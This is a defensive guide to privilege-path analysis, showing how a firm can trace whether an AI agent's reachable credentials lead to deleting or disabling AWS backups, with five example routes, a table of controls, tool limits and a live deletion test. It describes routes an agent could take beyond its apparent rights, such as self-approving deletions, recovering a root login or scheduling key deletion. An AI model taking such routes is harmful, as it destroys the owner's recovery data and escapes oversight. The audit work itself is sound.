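A list of the credentials an agent can reach is only the start of an audit, because each credential may lead to others. In privilege-path analysis, the owner draws the firm's systems as a graph to trace where the credentials lead and check whether the agent can reach any operation that would destroy the backups. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) explains that an ordinary policy review misses such paths because each step looks reasonable by itself and only the order of the steps makes them dangerous.

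### Drawing the graph

The nodes are identities (people, roles and programs), credentials (passwords, tokens and login keys) and resources (databases, mailboxes, vaults and encryption keys). An arrow from one node to another has one of three meanings:

- "Can act as" means that whoever controls the first node can use the second node's permissions. A token leads to its user in this way.
- "Can change" means that the first node can alter the second node's code, settings or password. Someone who can rewrite a program can usually act as that program too.
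- "Can delete" is the destructive end of a path. Here it also covers shortening retention, stopping new backups, destroying a key and closing an account.

The owner marks the agent's node as reached, follows every "can act as" and "can change" arrow from it, and marks the nodes at the other end. The owner repeats this from each newly marked node until there are no new nodes to mark. If any marked node has a "can delete" arrow to the backups, the agent can delete them.

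Approvals need an extra rule because they require several nodes at once. Let R be the set of nodes the agent can reach and S the set of approvers. If an operation needs k approvals, the agent can supply them all itself when |R ∩ S| ≥ k. Suppose a firm requires approval from two of its three approvers. If two of them sign in through a system the agent administers, the agent can approve its own request.

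A hypergraph is a graph in which one edge can join more than two nodes. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) uses one to look for chains of roles in an example AWS organization with 250 users and 45 roles. SpecterOps handles a similar problem in AWSHound by merging steps. If an identity can create a role, give it administrator rights and then assume it, that identity can take over the account, so AWSHound draws a single arrow from the identity to the account. Those three permissions belong to one identity, but approvals should come from different people, so an owner will probably have to add approvals to the graph by hand.

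### A retailer with five routes

Suppose an online retailer has an AWS organization with a management account, a production account and a backup account. An AI agent on a developer's laptop has administrator rights in production. It also sets up new employees in Entra ID and manages the company's mail and phone systems. Every night, AWS Backup copies the customer database to a vault in the backup account and keeps each copy for 30 days. The vault has no lock, and its encryption key is in the backup account.

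The agent could destroy the backups in five ways, even though its production role has no permissions in the backup account. Someone who reviewed only that role would wrongly conclude that the backups were safe.

The first is through the deployment pipeline, which installs new software. The pipeline runs in production, but someone once gave it a role in the management account so that it could set up new accounts. Because the agent can change the pipeline, it can run a job with that role. The job can then enter the backup account through OrganizationAccountAccessRole and delete the copies. An agent might do this innocently if someone asked it to remove old snapshots across the company to save money.

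SpecterOps built a demonstration organization with a longer path of this kind. The path started with a user in the development account who could only update the code of certain functions, and went through staging and production to the management account. SpecterOps planted the weaknesses, but says it has seen each step in real environments.

The second route is the shared identity provider. Staff use Entra ID to sign in to both accounts, and one group has administrator rights in the backup account. The agent can add a user it controls to that group and sign in as that user.

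The third route is the backup account's root login. Recovering it requires access to both its email address, which is on the company's domain, and its phone number, which is on the company's phone system. The agent administers both systems, so it could recover the login alone, even though requiring both looks like a two-person control. An agent is unlikely to take this route by accident.

The fourth route makes backed-up customer details unreadable without entering the backup account. The retailer's application encrypts these details with a key in production before storing them in the database. AWS Backup then encrypts each copy again with the vault's key, but reading the details still requires the production key. If the agent deletes that key, the retailer can restore the database but can't read the customer details. The live application would fail as soon as the agent scheduled the deletion,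 so staff would probably notice in time to cancel it, but they might not if the key protected only old records.

The fifth is a token on disk, as at PocketOS. A developer wrote a script to test restores and left an access key for the backup account in a file on the laptop. The key can restore and delete recovery points, but has no other administrator rights.

It is hard to say how many real firms resemble this one. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but a count of accidents does not measure what share of agents hold excessive rights. Cyera also sells products for controlling agents, so it benefits from a large number. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) claims that many AWS roles carry permissions their authors never intended, but it gives no figure, and SpecterOps sells a product that finds such permissions.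 A firm will learn more from drawing its own graph than from either source.

### One control at a time

The retailer considers five controls:

- A compliance lock on the backup vault, after its grace time has ended.
- A separate identity provider for the backup and management accounts, so that nobody can sign in to either through production's Entra ID.
- A separate organization for the backup account. The retailer keeps the same identity provider, root mailbox and phone number.
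- Approval by two people before anyone deletes a recovery point or shortens its retention. AWS's approval teams do not cover these operations, so the retailer builds its own process and uses a service control policy to stop anyone in the backup account from bypassing it. The approvers sign in through Entra ID.
- A new home for the application's key, in an account where production can use the key but cannot delete it.

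The table shows the effect of each control when the retailer applies it alone. "Delayed" means the agent can still start the destruction, but AWS waits at least seven days before completing it.

| Control | Pipeline | Identity provider | Root mailbox | Key in production | Token on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Open | Open | Delayed | Open |
| Compliance lock | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | **Closed** |
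| Separate identity provider | Open | **Closed** | Open | Delayed | Open |
| Separate organization | **Closed** | Open | Open | Delayed | Open |
| Approval | Open | Open | Delayed | Delayed | **Closed** |
| Key moved | Open | Open | Open | **Closed** | Open |

The lock is the best single control because it leaves no way to destroy the backups within a week. The first three routes remain open, since an administrator in the backup account can still schedule the deletion of the vault's key, and someone in the management account can still close the backup account. The retailer can reverse either action if staff notice in time.

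Requiring approval gives limited protection. An agent that takes the pipeline route can detach the service control policy from the management account. An agent that administers Entra ID can sign in as both approvers. Having at least one approver sign in outside Entra ID would only delay an agent on the identity provider route, because it could still enter the backup account and schedule the deletion of the vault's key.

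All five controls together would not fully close the root mailbox route, so the retailer also needs custody rules that keep the mailbox and phone out of production.

Moving the key also takes time because the retailer cannot transfer an AWS key from one account to another. It has to create a new key and encrypt the customer details again. Copies made before the change depend on the old key until they expire, so the retailer has to protect that key for another 30 days.

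Some routes are much easier to remove than to guard. The retailer could delete the saved access key and remove the pipeline's management role in an afternoon, whereas setting up a second organization would take far more work. But someone may save another access key later, and the lock would still protect the recovery points if that happened, so the retailer should both remove these routes and use the lock.

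### Stopped backups under a lock

Despite these controls, the agent can remove the copy rule in production in one step. Even the lock protects only copies that have already arrived.

AWS sets each recovery point's retention period when it creates the backup, and an AWS support engineer confirms that recovery points in a locked vault still expire on schedule. Suppose the retailer's last nightly copy arrives on 1 June. After d days, 30 − d copies remain and the newest is d days old. On 15 June, 16 copies remain and the newest is two weeks old. On 1 July the last copy expires, and the vault is empty but still locked.

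The retailer therefore has 30 days to notice the problem and fix it. If staff check the vault every c days and need r days to get copying running again, c + r must be less than 30. A monthly check is too slow, because copying could stop the day after one check and all the existing copies could expire before the next. With a weekly check and three days for repairs, the retailer would have a new copy within 10 days at worst.

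If the agent also deleted the live database on the tenth day, the retailer would still lose 10 days of orders. It should therefore set an alert for the first missed nightly backup. The alert should run in the backup account, because the agent could switch off an alert in production.

### What AWS's automated reasoning can prove

Nobody could draw the graph by hand for a firm with hundreds of accounts. AWS can simulate whether an identity may perform a given action, but SpecterOps points out that each request covers only one identity in one account.

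AWS IAM Access Analyzer takes a more general approach based on a system called Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes how Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula. The variables are the identity making the request, the action, the resource and conditions such as the network address. The formula is true when at least one "allow" statement matches the request and no "deny" statement does. A solver program then searches for a request that makes the formula true.

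An owner can use the solver to check whether anyone outside a chosen group can read a file. If it finds a request that works, that request is an example of the problem. If it proves that none exists, the policy blocks every such request, including ones nobody thought to test.

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but access in AWS often depends on several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role in one account that is used to request read access to a storage bucket in another. If the bucket's policy trusts the whole first account without naming the role, the role's own policy must also allow the request. Checking the two policies separately and combining the answers gives the wrong result.

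The researchers' model follows how permission passes from the account to the role. They tested it on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and its results matched those of AWS's real authorization system every time. They also found two cases that AWS's documentation had not fully described. The tests are strong evidence that the model is accurate, although all the researchers work for AWS and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the system's code is private.

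In June 2025, AWS (2025) added a feature to Access Analyzer that lists every user and role in an organization with access to selected resources. It covers only S3 storage buckets, DynamoDB tables and streams, and RDS database snapshots, so the retailer cannot use it to find out who has access to its AWS Backup vaults. Access Analyzer checks encryption keys and the trust policies of roles only for access from outside, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*.

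The retailer chooses which accounts AWS treats as trusted. If its zone of trust is the whole organization, AWS does not report access from the management and production accounts. If the zone is only the backup account, AWS should report OrganizationAccountAccessRole, because that role accepts identities from the management account. This check is free and is probably the quickest way for an owner to find who can enter a backup account.

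AWS also offers a ready-made rule, *backup-recovery-point-manual-deletion-disabled*, which checks that the vault's policy denies deleting recovery points, changing their retention, and replacing the policy. A vault that passes this check can still be lost if someone closes the account or destroys the key.

### Tools that follow a chain

Access Analyzer's list shows which identities have access to a resource, but the retailer also needs to know how the agent could act as one of them.

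NCC Group's *Principal Mapper* is a free program that models AWS users and roles as a graph and follows the links between them. It can find a user who cannot read a file but could start a virtual machine that can read it. According to Steringer's *Tool Release* (2021), the program also stores policies attached to storage buckets, encryption keys, message topics and queues. That list does not include backup vaults, so an owner has to check the vault's policy separately. ramimac's *An AWS IAM Security Tooling Reference* (2024) mentions a fork that other developers have maintained more recently.

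BloodHound, from SpecterOps, stores a graph of this kind and finds paths through it. The free program AWSHound collects the data from AWS without changing anything. It draws an arrow only if all the relevant policies together allow the action. In SpecterOps' example, one policy would let a deployment role run code as an administrator, but a second policy caps the role's permissions and prevents this. A tool that checked only the first policy would report a path that does not exist.

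In one organization with more than 500 accounts, AWSHound produced a graph of about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million arrows in roughly 15 minutes. It does not collect data from AWS Backup, but the owner can still search for paths to administrator rights in the backup account and add the step from those rights to backup deletion by hand.

Microsoft Security Exposure Management covers Azure, AWS and Google Cloud as well as office networks, but its standard reports are poorly suited to tracing an agent's path to the backups. According to Microsoft's *Overview of attack paths*, cloud paths start from something exposed to the outside. An agent with a valid administrator role is already inside, so the report could list no paths even if the agent could reach the backups. Paths through office networks stop once they reach a domain administrator, so they would not show the next step to a domain-joined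 Veeam server. Microsoft introduced both limits in September 2025 to focus on the most urgent threats.

Customers can also write their own queries against Microsoft's underlying graph, which is the better option here. They should first mark their backup vaults as critical assets, because Microsoft warns that the reports may otherwise be incomplete.

### What the tools would miss

No single tool would show all five of the retailer's routes.

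| Route | What the owner may have to add by hand |
|---|---|
| Pipeline | The first step, if the pipeline runs on a service the tool does not cover. AWSHound does not yet cover CodeBuild, AWS's own build service. |
| Identity provider | The link from Entra ID groups to AWS accounts. AWSHound does not collect IAM Identity Center assignments. |
| Root mailbox | Who administers the mailbox, the domain and the phone number |
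| Key in production | The fact that data inside the backups needs the key |
| Token on disk | The token itself and what it can open |

SpecterOps' paid product, BloodHound Enterprise, covers more of the connections between providers. Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026) reports that the product combines Active Directory, Entra ID, Okta, GitHub, Jamf and AWS in one graph, and now includes Microsoft's identities for AI agents. This coverage should help with the pipeline and identity provider routes. The graph would still omit a domain registrar, a phone company or a backup vendor's console.

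AWSHound can show who may read a password stored in AWS, but it never collects the password, so it cannot show what the password opens. Omitting passwords is sensible, because a file containing every secret in the company would be dangerous. Someone therefore has to search the agent's machine for saved credentials and add each one to the graph.

The tools can also show paths that don't work and miss paths that do. If AWSHound cannot tell whether a condition will hold, such as whether the user will have a second factor, it assumes that an attacker can meet it, so some of the paths it draws will fail in practice. If it cannot enter an account, it skips it, so a path may be absent only because the data is missing. The owner should check the log for skipped accounts before trusting a result that shows no paths.

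AWSHound and its results need protection too. To collect data from a whole organization, AWSHound can sign in from the management account through OrganizationAccountAccessRole, one of the links the retailer is worried about, so the retailer should run it on a machine that the agent cannot use. Microsoft reports that Storm-0501 used AzureHound, the equivalent collector for Azure, to map its victim's systems and look for paths to higher privileges. If the retailer left a finished graph in production, an intruder could use it instead of doing that mapping.

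### A live deletion test

The most direct check is to try deleting a backup that nobody needs. The retailer can do this in five steps:

1. A backup administrator makes a recovery point from an empty test database and copies it to the real vault. If the vault has a minimum retention period, the copy's retention should be a few days longer than that, so that there is something to shorten.
2. A person sits at the agent's machine and lists every credential the agent can reach, including saved profiles and keys in files.
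3. With each credential in turn, the person tries to shorten the test copy's retention by one day.
4. The person then tries to delete the copy with each credential that can reach the vault.
5. The person records the exact response each time, and checks whether the attempts triggered an alert.

The person should send these requests by hand, using the test copy's full identifier. Telling the agent to try deleting a backup would be risky, because it might delete the wrong one.

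At the retailer, AWS would deny both operations to the agent's production role, which has no rights in the backup account, but would allow them with the access key from the restore script. A team that tested only the role would wrongly report that the agent could not delete backups.

The error message from a refused deletion can indicate which control blocked it. If AWS reports that the credential lacks permission, the agent might still be able to get permission another way. If the vault has a lock, AWS returns "RecoveryPoint cannot be deleted or updated (Backup vault configured with Lock)", which suggests that the credential had permission and only the lock prevented the deletion. The retailer should then check that the lock is in compliance mode, not governance mode.

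Running the test before locking the vault, as well as after, helps rule out other causes of a later refusal, such as a mistyped identifier. In an AWS demonstration, the user successfully shortens a test backup's retention from two days to one before locking the vault.

A successful deletion proves that the agent has a route to the backups, but a refusal proves only that one credential could not delete one recovery point on that day. The retailer should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's access, the pipeline or the sign-in system. It should not carry out every test in full. For example, nobody should close the backup account to see whether it is possible. To test key deletion, staff can create a spare key in production, schedule its deletion with the agent's role and then cancel the deletion.

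If the refused attempts produce no alert outside production, the retailer should fix that first. Otherwise an agent could try credentials until one worked, and the retailer might not notice until a backup was missing.
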